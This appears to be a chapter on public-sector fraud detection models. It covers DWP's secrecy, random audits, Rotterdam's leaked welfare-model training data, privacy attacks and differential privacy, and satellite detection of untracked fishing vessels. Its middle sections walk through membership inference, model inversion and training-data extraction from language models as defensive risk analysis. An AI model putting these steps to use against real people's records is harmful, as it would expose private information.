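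Critics have had more success with requests for results. PublicTechnology's *Parliament pushes DWP for info on impact of AI on benefit claims* reports that Meg Hillier, then chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, told DWP it could publish how many people had their claims delayed or reduced without revealing how its models treat particular types of claimant. The department had argued that even these figures might help fraudsters. According to Think Digital Partners' *DWP criticised for lack of transparency around automation and AI use* (2024), DWP also withheld the results of a fairness analysis of the advances model for the same reason, but said they raised no immediate concerns of discrimination.

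The Public Law Project, a legal charity, eventually obtained an 11-page fairness analysis. It showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP's fear had some basis, because a gang that steals identities can choose whose to steal and would prefer those the model rarely flags. But disclosing the results let outsiders question the department's reassurance.

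Agencies can also go too far by hiding whether they use AI at all, since a bare yes or no gives an evader little help. A specialist in research tax relief asked the UK tax authority, HMRC, whether its compliance team used large language models. HMRC first confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it, then said it should have neither confirmed nor denied holding it, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025). The First-tier Tribunal allowed his appeal in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025).

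In late 2026, DWP still mostly favours secrecy. It is testing a machine learning model that picks Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether a claim is correct. The department told IBTimes UK that some of the criteria must stay confidential (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*). The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error.

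A member of Parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The answer on 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This statement is compatible with the trial, because a case review is not formally a fraud investigation, but a claimant whom the model selects may not notice much difference between the two.

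### What secrecy is worth

Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the advances model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That is at most about £700 per request. If publishing every detail had made the model useless, the direct loss would have been at most about £1.7 million a year, not counting the effect of anyone the model deterred. More may be at stake with the new trial, since DWP credits Targeted Case Reviews as a whole with preventing £1.7 billion in incorrect payments.

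Secrecy works best against people who get one attempt, and less well against the organised groups that DWP fears most, because these groups can submit many claims and learn from the decisions. Secrecy still slows them down, because each trial claim takes time, may use up a stolen identity and risks getting them caught. It helps more if the agency also looks for repeated, slightly altered claims.

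Letters to rejected applicants are another source of clues. Miller suggests that agencies put less detail in them, but people need to know the reasons for a decision to challenge a mistake in it. An agency can often tell a claimant which fact it disputes, such as his address, without listing the weights that led an officer to look at his file.

Agencies could sensibly publish the types of data used, the number of people affected and the error rates for different groups, while keeping exact weights and thresholds from the public. Independent reviewers should see everything. Publishing the error rates would carry some of the identity-theft risk described above, but outsiders cannot detect discrimination without them. Withholding the model files would also help protect privacy, since training data leaked from Rotterdam's welfare fraud model.

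Fraud checks depend less on secrecy when they use evidence the claimant does not control. In October 2026 DWP issued its first notice requiring banks to flag benefit recipients who may have too much in savings or have stayed abroad too long. DWP announced this publicly in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* and expects to save £1.2 billion by 2030/31. Banks look only at relevant accounts that receive benefits, so a claimant might still keep savings where the check does not reach.

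### Random audits of unflagged cases

An agency that investigates only flagged cases cannot tell whether evasion is rising. Fewer flags could mean that people have become more honest or have learned to stay below the threshold. A *random audit* selects cases by lot, so a low score offers no protection against it.

Suppose the invented tax authority audits 1,000 randomly chosen returns that its model did not flag and finds that 12 seriously understate income. The estimated miss rate, the share of unflagged returns that seriously understate income, is 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%. Another sample could have given a slightly different rate, so the authority also calculates a 95% interval, which runs from about 0.6% to 2.1%.

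With the original threshold of 70, the authority left 93,700 returns unflagged. A miss rate of 1.2% implies that about 1,100 of these were understated, with a range of roughly 600 to 2,000. The model caught 1,400, so it may be missing almost 45% of all understated returns. That is much more worrying than the 1.2%, which describes the same result as a share of unflagged returns.

The authority expected 600 misses, or about 6 in a sample of 1,000. If that rate still held, a sample would contain 12 or more misses only about 3% of the time. Finding 12 is therefore a reason to suspect that taxpayers have learned to evade the model, and to check what the 12 returns have in common. If most contain amounts such as 1,987, the round-number indicator has probably stopped working. A sample of 4,000 with the same miss rate would narrow the interval to about 0.9% to 1.6%.

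Random audits take a lot of staff time. At an assumed ten hours each, 1,000 audits take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six officers. The same officers could have audited 1,000 flagged returns and found about 220 understated ones instead of 12. The random sample also puts 988 taxpayers through an audit that finds nothing seriously wrong. The 1.2% rate is an underestimate if auditors miss some hidden income, as they may with cash.

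Without random enquiries, it is harder to tell whether fraud has fallen, as DWP's figures for Universal Credit advances show. The department estimates that fraud fell from between £20 million and £85 million in 2021/22 to between £0 and £60 million in 2024/25. It has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the amount precisely, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of the department's letter to Parliament. The two ranges overlap between £20 million and £60 million, so the estimates alone cannot rule out that fraud stayed the same or rose.

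Random audits would also help with the dispute over SyRI's problem districts. If officials investigate only the districts a model flags, they find fraud only there, and the next model is trained on those results. A random sample drawn from every district would show whether the flagged ones have more fraud, and the agency could publish the result without revealing the model's indicators.

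## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model and the leakage of training data

The Dutch State refused to show a court how SyRI worked, but the city of Rotterdam let journalists examine its fraud model. The city gave them the code, the documentation and eventually the model itself. It refused to give them the training data, but then accidentally sent it to them.

### The model and its training records

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits, too many for the city to interview regularly. In 2017 the city began using a model, first built by the consulting firm Accenture, to help choose whom to call in. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the version from 2020 and 2021, which they examined for the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

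The model combined 315 variables into a risk score between 0 and 1. They included age, gender, district, skill in Dutch and the number of days someone had lived at their address. Fifty-four of the variables recorded caseworkers' subjective judgements, according to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an investigation by WIRED and Lighthouse Reports that the Pulitzer Center republished. The system turned any general comment from a caseworker into a 1 and an empty field into a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

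The model was a *gradient boosting machine*, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. It had 500 trees, and each new one was trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Each tree contained up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was a woman, and ended in a value. The city ranked recipients by score and usually investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people from the top of the list.

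Rotterdam had trained the model on the records of 12,707 people it had investigated. About half of them had broken the rules, compared with around 21% of people it checked at random. Anyone who recognised a neighbour in these records would learn that the city had investigated them.

### How the records got out

Lighthouse Reports sent freedom of information requests to governments across Europe. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. The city also provided its list of variables, evaluations of the model and handbook for data scientists. It released the model file after about a year of negotiations, when it faced possible court action.

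Rotterdam withheld the training data on privacy grounds and instead gave the reporters an HTML file of histograms, bar charts that show how many people have each value of a variable. The charts displayed only totals, but the reporters found the individual records behind them in the file's source code, without attacking the model or breaking into a computer. Rotterdam confirmed the mistake, told them that "this should not have happened" and reported it to its privacy officer.

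The rows contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. Removing such details or replacing them with codes, while keeping one row per person, is called *pseudonymisation*. It often fails to hide people from those who know them. Suppose a man knows that the city has interviewed his neighbour Noor, who is 24. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27. If half were women, spread evenly over the nine districts in the data, about three rows would fit her. Her first language or the number of her children would probably show which row was hers. He could then read how long her last relationship lasted and whether she had money problems.

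The reporters moved the file to a secure location, restricted access and consulted privacy experts and media lawyers. They decided to keep it for their analysis and delete it after publication. For one published chart, they slightly changed the scores of 1,000 people so that nobody could identify a person from an exact score. Someone who had the model and all of Noor's details could otherwise have calculated her score and found her on the chart. The change prevents this only if it is larger than the gaps between neighbouring scores.

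### What the reporters could calculate

With the model and realistic records, the reporters could test how risk scores differed between groups. They made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, left everything else the same, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. In a similar test, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be in that group as people with good Dutch.

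They also tested a typical 30-year-old man, who ranked 16,815th on a list where places above 27,000 risked investigation. When they changed him into a woman with two children who had recently left a long relationship and struggled to pay her bills, the ranking rose 11,902 places, to 28,717. A dishonest claimant with the same file could look for ways to lower a score.

The reporters could not tell whether the model's flags were justified, because the city withheld the outcomes of the investigations. Some groups may have broken the rules more often, or investigators may have checked them more. Rotterdam's own evaluation found that checks based on the model were only 50% better at finding violations than random checks. If random checks found violations in 21% of cases, checks based on the model would have found them in about 32%.

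Rotterdam accepted the findings of bias and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said the city had shared the model to be open and to learn from others. The city asked the reporters to delete the training data. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) points out that the public had waited six years for a full picture of the system.

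### The end of the model

The city had already stopped using the model by then, though accounts of the date range from mid-2021 to early 2022. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) states that staff finished the last checks based on the model during 2021. Outside auditors had found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results, according to a companion article from the Pulitzer Center.

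Rotterdam then began to develop a replacement and planned to train it only on people selected at random, to keep old biases out of the new model. This would also have made a leak less harmful, since a person's presence in the data would have shown only that the city had picked them at random. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a reply to a councillor's questions, confirms that the city had paused this work by September 2023. The city later abandoned the project because it could not rule out bias, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*.

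The same register entry states that the model did not process age. Braun and colleagues found that age was by far its most important variable, which they could show only because they had the city's files. The city also told the councillor that the interviews were routine checks, not fraud investigations. But Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* found that hundreds of people with high scores had lost their benefits.

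### Theft of stored data: Perceptics

Records can also leak when someone steals a stored copy, and the agency may not know that the copy exists. In 2018 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was testing face recognition on people in vehicles at a border crossing in Texas. Perceptics, a company best known for licence plate readers, worked on the pilot as a subcontractor.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in *Review of CBP's Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020) that Perceptics had copied travellers' images from CBP's equipment to its own network between August 2018 and January 2019, without CBP's knowledge or permission. In 2019 an attacker broke into that network and compromised about 184,000 of the images. At least 19 of them appeared on the dark web, a part of the internet that requires special software to reach.

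The inspector general found that Perceptics had broken the department's security and privacy rules, and that CBP had made it easy to do so. CBP kept the images on an unencrypted device, and its controls did not stop a contractor from copying them to a portable drive. The report recommended restrictions on USB devices, stronger encryption and routine checks of suppliers' equipment. CBP agreed to make these changes, but they could not undo the leak, and travellers cannot replace their faces as they would a stolen password.

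Perceptics was already breaking the rules, so a contract that forbids copying would not have been enough. Encryption would have helped if the maintenance staff had no key. A supplier that needs to see real images to repair a camera could view them on CBP's premises, under supervision, and leave without a copy.

### Membership inference

An attacker without access to the training records can still learn about them from a model's answers. Kiribuchi and colleagues list six ways to gather information about training data from a model, including membership inference, which tests whether a person's record was in the data.

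It works because models often fit the records they have seen more closely than new ones. Suppose an attacker has Noor's details and suspects that the city once investigated her and found an error. He could proceed as follows:

1. He collects records that resemble the city's training data.
2. He trains 100 models that include Noor's record, labelled as a case with an error, and 100 models that leave it out.
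3. He asks each of these *shadow models* to score her.
4. He gets her score from the city's model and checks which group it resembles.

Suppose the city's model gives her a score of 0.79. Of the models trained with her record, 40 give a score close to 0.79, compared with five of those trained without it. The score is therefore 40 / 5 = 8 times as likely if her record was in the training data. If the attacker first thought there was a 50% chance that it was, the chance is now 8 / (8 + 1), or about 89%. If he first thought the chance was 10%, it is now about 47%.

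The attacker does most of the work on his own computers and needs only one answer from the real model. In Rotterdam, the hard part would have been getting Noor's values for all 315 variables. A stranger would rarely have them, but a member of staff might, or someone who had stolen another copy of the benefit records.

The attack works better on some models than on others. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced the shadow-model method in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017) and tested it on tables of shopping and hospital records. For models trained on shopping records, its median accuracy was 94% with Google's training service and 74% with Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy on the hospital records exceeded 70%.

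Later work extended the attack to models that generate artificial tables, which agencies sometimes hope to share in place of real ones. Wu, Pang and colleagues, in *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025), found that attacks designed for image generators worked poorly on these models. They built an attack for tables instead and won all four tracks of a competition.

Large language models are harder targets because each record is a tiny part of the training set. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained many language models of up to one billion parameters for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). In realistic settings, their attack ranked a text from the training data above an unseen one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

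Language models can still expose sensitive records because they can repeat passages from their training data word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report recovering more than 10,000 passages of ChatGPT's training data with about $200 of queries. The attacker does not need to know anyone's record beforehand. An agency that trained a language model on case notes would face a greater risk from this kind of extraction than from membership inference.

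### Model inversion

In *model inversion*, an attacker uses a model's output to infer a fact about a person. Suppose he knows Noor's score, 0.61, and everything in her record except whether she has money problems. He enters her record twice, once with money problems and once without. The model gives 0.61 with them and 0.52 without, so she probably has them.

Often several values fit the score about equally well. The attacker then also considers how common each one is. If v is a possible value of the missing fact, he chooses the v that maximises

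P(v) × P(score | v, known facts).

The first term is the share of people who have that value, and the second is the probability of the observed score if Noor has it. Names for these attacks vary. Kiribuchi and colleagues separate attribute inference, which targets a missing fact like this one, from model inversion, while the NIST catalogue groups both under reconstruction.

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a medical model in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014). The model used a patient's background and genes to recommend a dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. With access to the model and some demographic information about a patient, they could predict the patient's genetic markers.

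Model inversion can also reveal facts about people who were never in the training data. Noor's score depends on her money problems whether or not the city trained the model on her record. Model inversion leaks training data only to the extent that it works better on people in the data than on others. This affects the choice of defence, because some methods hide who was in the data without hiding the patterns the model learned.

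### Differential privacy

The best-known of these methods is *differential privacy*. It limits how much one person's record can change the result of a calculation, such as a trained model or a published table. The calculation must include some randomness, so that the same data can give different results. A method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

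Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) allows for a small probability that the limit fails. To train a model this way, developers usually cap each record's influence at every step and then add random noise.

If δ is zero, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with Noor's record as without it. In the earlier example the attacker saw a score that was eight times as likely. At ε = 1 he could never see a ratio above e, which is about 2.72. If he starts from a 50% belief that she was in the data, he can reach at most

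e^ε / (1 + e^ε) = 2.72 / 3.72 ≈ 73%.

The table gives this maximum for other values.

| ε | Highest belief from a 50% start | Highest belief from a 10% start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

At ε = 8 the guarantee means very little, since it allows an attacker to be nearly certain. Actual attacks usually fall far short of what the guarantee allows, so a model with ε = 8 may still resist them well. But an agency that relies on this is relying on tests of existing attacks, which don't guarantee protection against future ones. The agency should publish its ε, because "differentially private" alone could describe any row of the table.

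### What the noise costs

Rotterdam's histograms show why noise distorts the counts for small groups most. Suppose the city had used differential privacy to publish a histogram for each of the 315 variables. Adding or removing one person changes one bar in each histogram by one. A standard method adds noise to every bar, moving it up or down by an average of 1/ε people. The values of ε add up over all the histograms, so if a total of 1 is split evenly, each histogram gets 1/315 and each bar is off by an average of 315 people.

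A bar representing 6,000 people would still be useful, but the noise would hide the count of the 52 people under 27. With a total ε of 8, the average error falls to about 39 people, which is still most of that group. More refined privacy accounting needs less noise. The city could also reduce the error by publishing fewer charts. With ten histograms and a total ε of 1, the average error would be ten people.

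Models trained with differential privacy show the same pattern. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), found that accuracy fell much more for under-represented groups than for others. One of their models, which guessed gender from photographs, was less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and differential privacy widened the gap. Part of the reason is that differential privacy caps each record's influence, while a model needs to learn more from each member of a small group to describe that group well. For an enforcement agency, this could mean more false alarms among minorities in exchange for better protection of their records.

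The warfarin researchers also ran simulated clinical trials and found that differential privacy settings strong enough to stop their attack would have exposed patients to a higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death. Google accepted weaker performance when it trained VaultGemma (2025), a language model with one billion parameters, with differential privacy at an ε of at most 2. It likened the model's performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The privacy guarantee covers a single stretch of text, so it is weaker for a person who appears in many stretches.

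Rotterdam's model was only 50% better than chance, so it had little accuracy to lose. A city with such a model might do better to drop it and select people at random, as Rotterdam did, than to protect it.

### Which defences work against which leak

The main official advice is joint guidance on AI data security, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published with agencies from the United States, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends encryption, access controls, collecting less data, masking personal details and secure deletion. It also mentions differential privacy but warns that this technique can reduce accuracy. The table compares how such measures and a few others would affect each kind of leak.

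| Measure | Released files | Stolen copies | Inference from answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping fewer variables and records | Less to expose | Less to steal | Fewer people and facts to infer |
| Pseudonymisation | Stops casual readers | Stops casual readers | Little effect |
| Encryption and access controls | No effect once the agency sends a readable file | Strong if the thief has no key | No effect on permitted users |
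| Less detailed answers | No effect | No effect | Weakens the attack |
| Query limits | No effect | No effect | Stop bulk extraction, not a single test |
| Checks before release | Strong | No effect | Can stop the release of a leaky model |
| Differential privacy | Protects noisy tables and models, not raw records | Protects a stolen model, not raw records | Limits what answers reveal about membership |

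Keeping less data limits the harm from every kind of leak, including leaks of the raw records, which differential privacy does not protect. Rotterdam could have started by removing the 54 variables that recorded caseworkers' subjective judgements, which were intrusive and hard to defend as evidence of fraud. That would have left 261 variables. An agency could also delete records of old investigations once they no longer improve the model, although it may have to keep some in case a person challenges a decision.

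Pseudonymisation does little against inference because the attacker starts with a person he already knows. The joint guidance also recommends masking, which replaces real details with realistic false ones. Braun and colleagues generated an entirely synthetic dataset from the training records. It scored about 86% for resemblance to the original on a standard quality measure, and most of their tests gave similar results on both datasets. Rotterdam could have offered such a dataset at the start, but it would first have had to test the synthetic records for leaks, given the attacks that Wu and colleagues demonstrated.

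Less detailed answers can greatly reduce what an attacker learns. Suppose the city's model told users only whether Noor was in the top tenth. If 30 of the 100 models trained with her record and 20 of the 100 trained without it would put her there, that answer is 1.5 times as likely if her record was in the training data. The attacker's belief that it was would rise from 50% to 60%, compared with 89% when he saw the exact score. Under Rotterdam's plans for the replacement model, the official who interviewed a person would not know how the city had selected them, but that person still needs enough detail to challenge the city.

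Query limits did not matter in Rotterdam because the city gave reporters the model file, which they could run as often as they liked on their own computers. An agency that plans to release a model should therefore first test it for membership inference, assuming an attacker with unlimited attempts. If the model fails the test, the agency could let independent reviewers use it on the agency's premises instead. On-site access would also have been a safer way for Rotterdam to share the training data with the reporters.

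None of the ten practices in the joint guidance specifically covers checking a file before release, which is the step that failed in Rotterdam, but one is to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. If Rotterdam had extended this rule to charts made from the training data, someone would have had to approve the histograms as if they were the records.

A simple check is to have a colleague who did not make the file open it in a plain text editor and search for values from a known record. The file's size can also suggest that it contains hidden data. The full training data held about four million values (12,707 people times 315 variables), whereas 315 charts with 30 bars each need fewer than 10,000 numbers. Saving the charts as images would have removed the hidden records.

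## Untracked fishing vessels: independent sensors as redundancy

Fisheries agencies have far more sea to watch than their patrol boats can cover. They choose which vessels to inspect partly from position signals the vessels send, and a captain who wants to fish in a closed area can switch the signal off or falsify it. Radar satellites offer a second source of evidence, which the captain does not control.

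### Position signals and how captains defeat them

Many ships carry the *Automatic Identification System* (AIS), a radio device that broadcasts a ship's identity and position so that other ships can avoid it. Satellites and shore stations pick up the signal, and anyone can view much of the data. Many fishing vessels carry a separate *vessel monitoring system* (VMS), which reports to the authorities. In the EU, AIS sends a position every few seconds or minutes and VMS every one to two hours, according to the conservation group Oceana (2025). If a vessel switches off its AIS, only the country where it is registered can still track it, through VMS.

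Software can often recognise fishing from a vessel's track. A longliner, which sets a line with hundreds or thousands of hooks, moves slowly and changes course as it works. Suppose an agency's model reads AIS tracks and flags slow, irregular movement inside a marine reserve. A longliner's captain could evade the model in two ways. He could switch off his AIS before entering the reserve, which would leave the model with nothing to score, or he could broadcast a false track that runs straight past the reserve at ten knots, which the model would give a low score.

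Many gaps in a vessel's AIS track are innocent, because satellites receive AIS poorly in some coastal waters and some governments restrict the data from shore stations. Criminologists at Florida International University and Georgia Southern University examined more than 3,600 journeys off West Africa in which fishing vessels seemed to have switched off AIS on purpose. FIU's *Now you see them* reports that 11 ships accounted for 73% of these journeys. The researchers suggest boarding those ships first, though a gap alone does not prove illegal fishing.

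### Finding a ship by radar

*Synthetic aperture radar* sends radio pulses from a satellite and builds an image from the echoes. It works at night and through cloud. A metal ship shows up as a bright spot on a darker sea. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) used radar images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites to look for ships missing from public AIS data. The images date from 2017 to 2021 and cover more than 15% of the ocean, including the waters where over 75% of industrial activity takes place.

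The software worked in four steps:

1. It searched each image for pixels much brighter than the sea around them.
2. A neural network examined each bright spot, rejected those that were not real objects and estimated the length of the rest.
3. Other neural networks judged whether each vessel was a fishing vessel from its length and surroundings, such as the depth of the water and the distance to port.
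4. A matching program compared the detections with 53 billion AIS positions. A vessel without a match counted as *not publicly tracked*.

In the first step, the software flags a pixel of brightness x if

x > μ + nσ,

where μ is the average brightness of the surrounding sea, σ is its standard deviation, and n sets how strict the test is. Suppose μ is 10, σ is 2 and n is 22. The threshold is then 10 + 22 × 2 = 54, and Iker's boat, with a brightness of 60, stands out. On a rougher day μ might be 14 and σ 3, which raises the threshold to 80 and hides him.

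Matching is difficult because a ship may have sent its last AIS position several minutes before the satellite took the image. The program calculates where each broadcasting ship could have been at that moment and checks that its registered length fits the length estimated from radar. A false track should produce two mismatches, because radar shows a vessel in the reserve with no matching AIS signal and AIS shows a vessel outside the reserve where the image contains only sea.

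### How many vessels go untracked

Paolo and colleagues found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data, compared with 21–30% of other vessels. The ranges reflect different assumptions about how many of the detected vessels were fishing.

Some of the untracked activity was in places where AIS had shown little activity. From 2017 to 2019, the waters west of the Korean Peninsula had the highest density of fishing vessels in the world, which peaked each May while China banned fishing in its own waters. In the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, the radar images showed an average of more than 20 untracked fishing vessels a week. Not all untracked vessels were breaking the law, since the rules on who must carry AIS vary by country, vessel size and activity.

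The researchers measured how often radar misses ships by checking whether it had detected vessels that AIS placed in the imaged area within two minutes of when the image was taken.

| Vessel length | Share that radar detected |
|---|---|
| Over 50 m | More than 95% |
| 25–50 m | About 80% |
| 15–20 m | About 60% |
| Under 15 m | Less than half |

These figures may be too optimistic for small boats without AIS, because more of them may be made of wood or fibreglass, which reflect radar poorly. Many industrial fishing vessels are only 10 to 20 metres long, so their true number is probably well above what the study detected. Radar also misses more vessels when they are less than a kilometre apart, and the study left out waters within a kilometre of shore.

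False detections were a smaller problem, as at most about 2% of detections were not real vessels. This figure is a share of all detections, so it is a different measure from the false alarm rate used for tax returns and passports. The network that separated fishing vessels from others was less reliable, with 90.5% accuracy on test data.

Sentinel-1 covers little of the open ocean, where more fishing vessels use AIS. The open-ocean study *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vessels not broadcasting AIS made up about 35% of longline activity north of Madagascar but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

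### Two views of marine protected areas

Two studies published in July 2025 used radar and AIS to study marine protected areas and seemed to disagree. In *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing*, Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues (2025) detected industrial fishing in 47% of the world's coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024. Public systems did not track 67% of the vessels detected, or 80% of those in the most strictly protected areas. About two-thirds were also untracked in the EU, where vessels over 15 metres must carry AIS, according to the University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*.

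Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025), in *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres in these areas when the satellite passed, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters. In The Invading Sea, the researchers describe the sample as nearly 1,400 areas, covering 7.9 million square kilometres, where the law bans all industrial fishing.

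Both results can be true. Seguin and colleagues included areas with weaker protection, many of which allow some fishing, and a large area can contain a few vessels while remaining mostly empty. The 80% is a share of the vessels present, so it can be high even where there are few of them. Captains who fish where it is illegal also have more reason to switch off their AIS. However, the studies are a weaker check on each other than they could be, because they use the same kind of satellite data and would both miss most boats under 15 metres.

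### From a satellite image to a fine

Comparing images with signals has led to sanctions. In May 2019, European and West African authorities searched more than 370,000 square kilometres off Guinea-Bissau, Guinea and Sierra Leone. The European Maritime Safety Agency's *Fisheries Control Use case PESCAO* reports that they detected 1,343 vessels and could not identify 870 of them. The data pointed to suspicious activities, and the authorities penalised two refrigerated cargo ships, among others.

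Patrols need to respond quickly because a satellite image is soon out of date. In July 2024 an image showed six vessels that were not reporting their positions in a protected area at Zélée Bank. A French patrol arrived about ten hours later and found them gone, according to EMSA. The inspectors learned that the vessels had moved 20 kilometres east and saw one stationary fishing vessel there.

Panama's largest case shows how hard it can be to turn a detection into a penalty. In January 2025 the authorities learned that longliners had entered Cordillera de Coiba, a Pacific reserve that bans longlining. The environment ministry asked a group of monitoring organisations for help, and they set an AI platform called Skylight to order a high-resolution satellite image whenever a vessel entered without AIS, according to Skylight's *Tip and Cue Case Study*. An image on 17 January showed 16 vessels.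 Mongabay's *Panama conducts large illegal fishing bust in protected Pacific waters* (2025) reports that some had switched off their AIS, and that aerial surveillance found some had also switched off their VMS.

Panamanian authorities seized seven vessels on 20 January and eventually investigated 21. Mongabay's *What happened to the vessels Panama busted in 2025 for fishing* (2026) found that the fisheries regulator used the vessels' own VMS tracks to fine 13 owners, mostly $10,000 each. The regulator dropped its cases against all seven seized vessels because several had no VMS and none had fishing gear in the water when officers boarded. A lawyer for a Panamanian environmental group objected that two of the seven had VMS and that the law required the others to carry it. The environment ministry separately penalised 13 of the 21 vessels, but those decisions were still under appeal.

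The satellite image could show that a vessel was in the reserve, but not that it had fished there, and owners said they were only passing through. Global Fishing Watch's *From Detection to Deterrence* reports that analysts studied the VMS tracks of 14 vessels over their whole journeys to separate ordinary navigation from apparent fishing. The regulator's approach was therefore harder on captains who kept a tracker running than on those who had none, which discourages tracking. Panama now plans to extend compulsory VMS to 119 more vessels.

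Global Fishing Watch, a monitoring organisation that took part in the case, says that vessel tracking shows less illegal activity in the reserve a year later. Tracking data would also show a decline if more captains had switched off their devices, so satellite images would be better evidence of deterrence. The free Sentinel-1 radar images would not be enough, because the 21 vessels were between 10.5 and 17.8 metres long and the radar misses many or most boats of these sizes.

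A 2026 Argentine rule presumes that a foreign vessel is breaking the law if it moves at less than six knots and makes fishing manoeuvres in the country's exclusive economic zone, according to Noticias Ambientales' *Argentina strengthens zero-tolerance policy*. Officials can then impose a fine without boarding the vessel. This makes remote detection much more useful. But a vessel with engine trouble may also move slowly and change course, so its owner needs a fair chance to explain.

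### What a second detector adds

Suppose an AIS model and a radar system each miss 10% of vessels that fish illegally and wrongly flag 1% of lawful ones. The chance that both miss the same vessel is

P(both miss) = P(AIS misses) × P(radar misses | AIS misses).

The last term is the chance that radar misses a vessel that the AIS model has missed. If the two systems fail independently, this chance is radar's overall miss rate of 10%, and both systems miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of vessels. But if radar misses half of the vessels that the AIS model misses, both miss 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%. Half of the vessels radar misses are then ones that the AIS model also misses, even though radar's overall miss rate is still 10%.

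The agency must also decide what to do when only one system raises an alarm. If it flags a vessel on either alarm, and false alarms are independent, the false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. The table shows the results of each possible rule for 100 illegal vessels and 10,000 lawful ones.

| Rule | Missed, independent failures | Missed, overlapping failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
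| AIS model alone | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Flag if either system raises an alarm | 1 | 5 | 199 |
| Flag only if both do | 19 | 15 | 1 |

Flagging a vessel when either system raises an alarm produces 99 more false alarms. That is 11 for each extra illegal vessel caught if the systems' failures are independent, and about 20 if they overlap. Requiring both alarms nearly eliminates false alarms but makes evasion easier, because an evader then needs to defeat only one system. An agency could use the looser rule to decide where to send an aircraft and the stricter one to decide which vessels to board.

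AIS and radar failures overlap because small boats are less likely to carry AIS and are also harder for radar to detect. An agency cannot measure this overlap from the two systems alone, because vessels that both miss leave no record. Random patrols, like random tax audits, could provide an estimate.

The calculation also changes when someone attacks one of the systems. Once Iker has switched off his AIS, the AIS model has a 100% chance of missing him, and detection depends entirely on radar. Even when a satellite passes over at the right time, radar misses about 40% of boats the length of his, though it would miss less than 5% of 60-metre trawlers. An agency should therefore judge a second detector by how well it performs once the first has been defeated.

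### Why similar models fail together

The agency could buy a second model that reads AIS tracks, perhaps from a different company. It might correct some of the first model's ordinary errors, but Iker's false track would fool both. The models Paolo and colleagues used to recognise fishing vessels have a milder version of this problem. The researchers trained two models on different squares of the ocean and averaged their results, which let them cover the whole map with models trained in different places. But both models use the same kinds of data, so both may confuse fishing boats with small pleasure boats near wealthy cities, where the two operate in the same waters.

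The roofer's tax return shows why an attack on one model often works on another, which researchers call *transfer*. His return had two vans (a), two round numbers (b) and one late report (c). Suppose the authority adds a second model with slightly different weights and flags the return if either score is 10 or more:

- Model 1: 3a + 2b + c = 11
- Model 2: 2a + 3b + c = 11

The roofer knows only model 1 and disguises one round number, at a cost of 1. His scores fall to 9 and 8, so neither model flags him. The attack transfers because both models give weight to the clue he removed.

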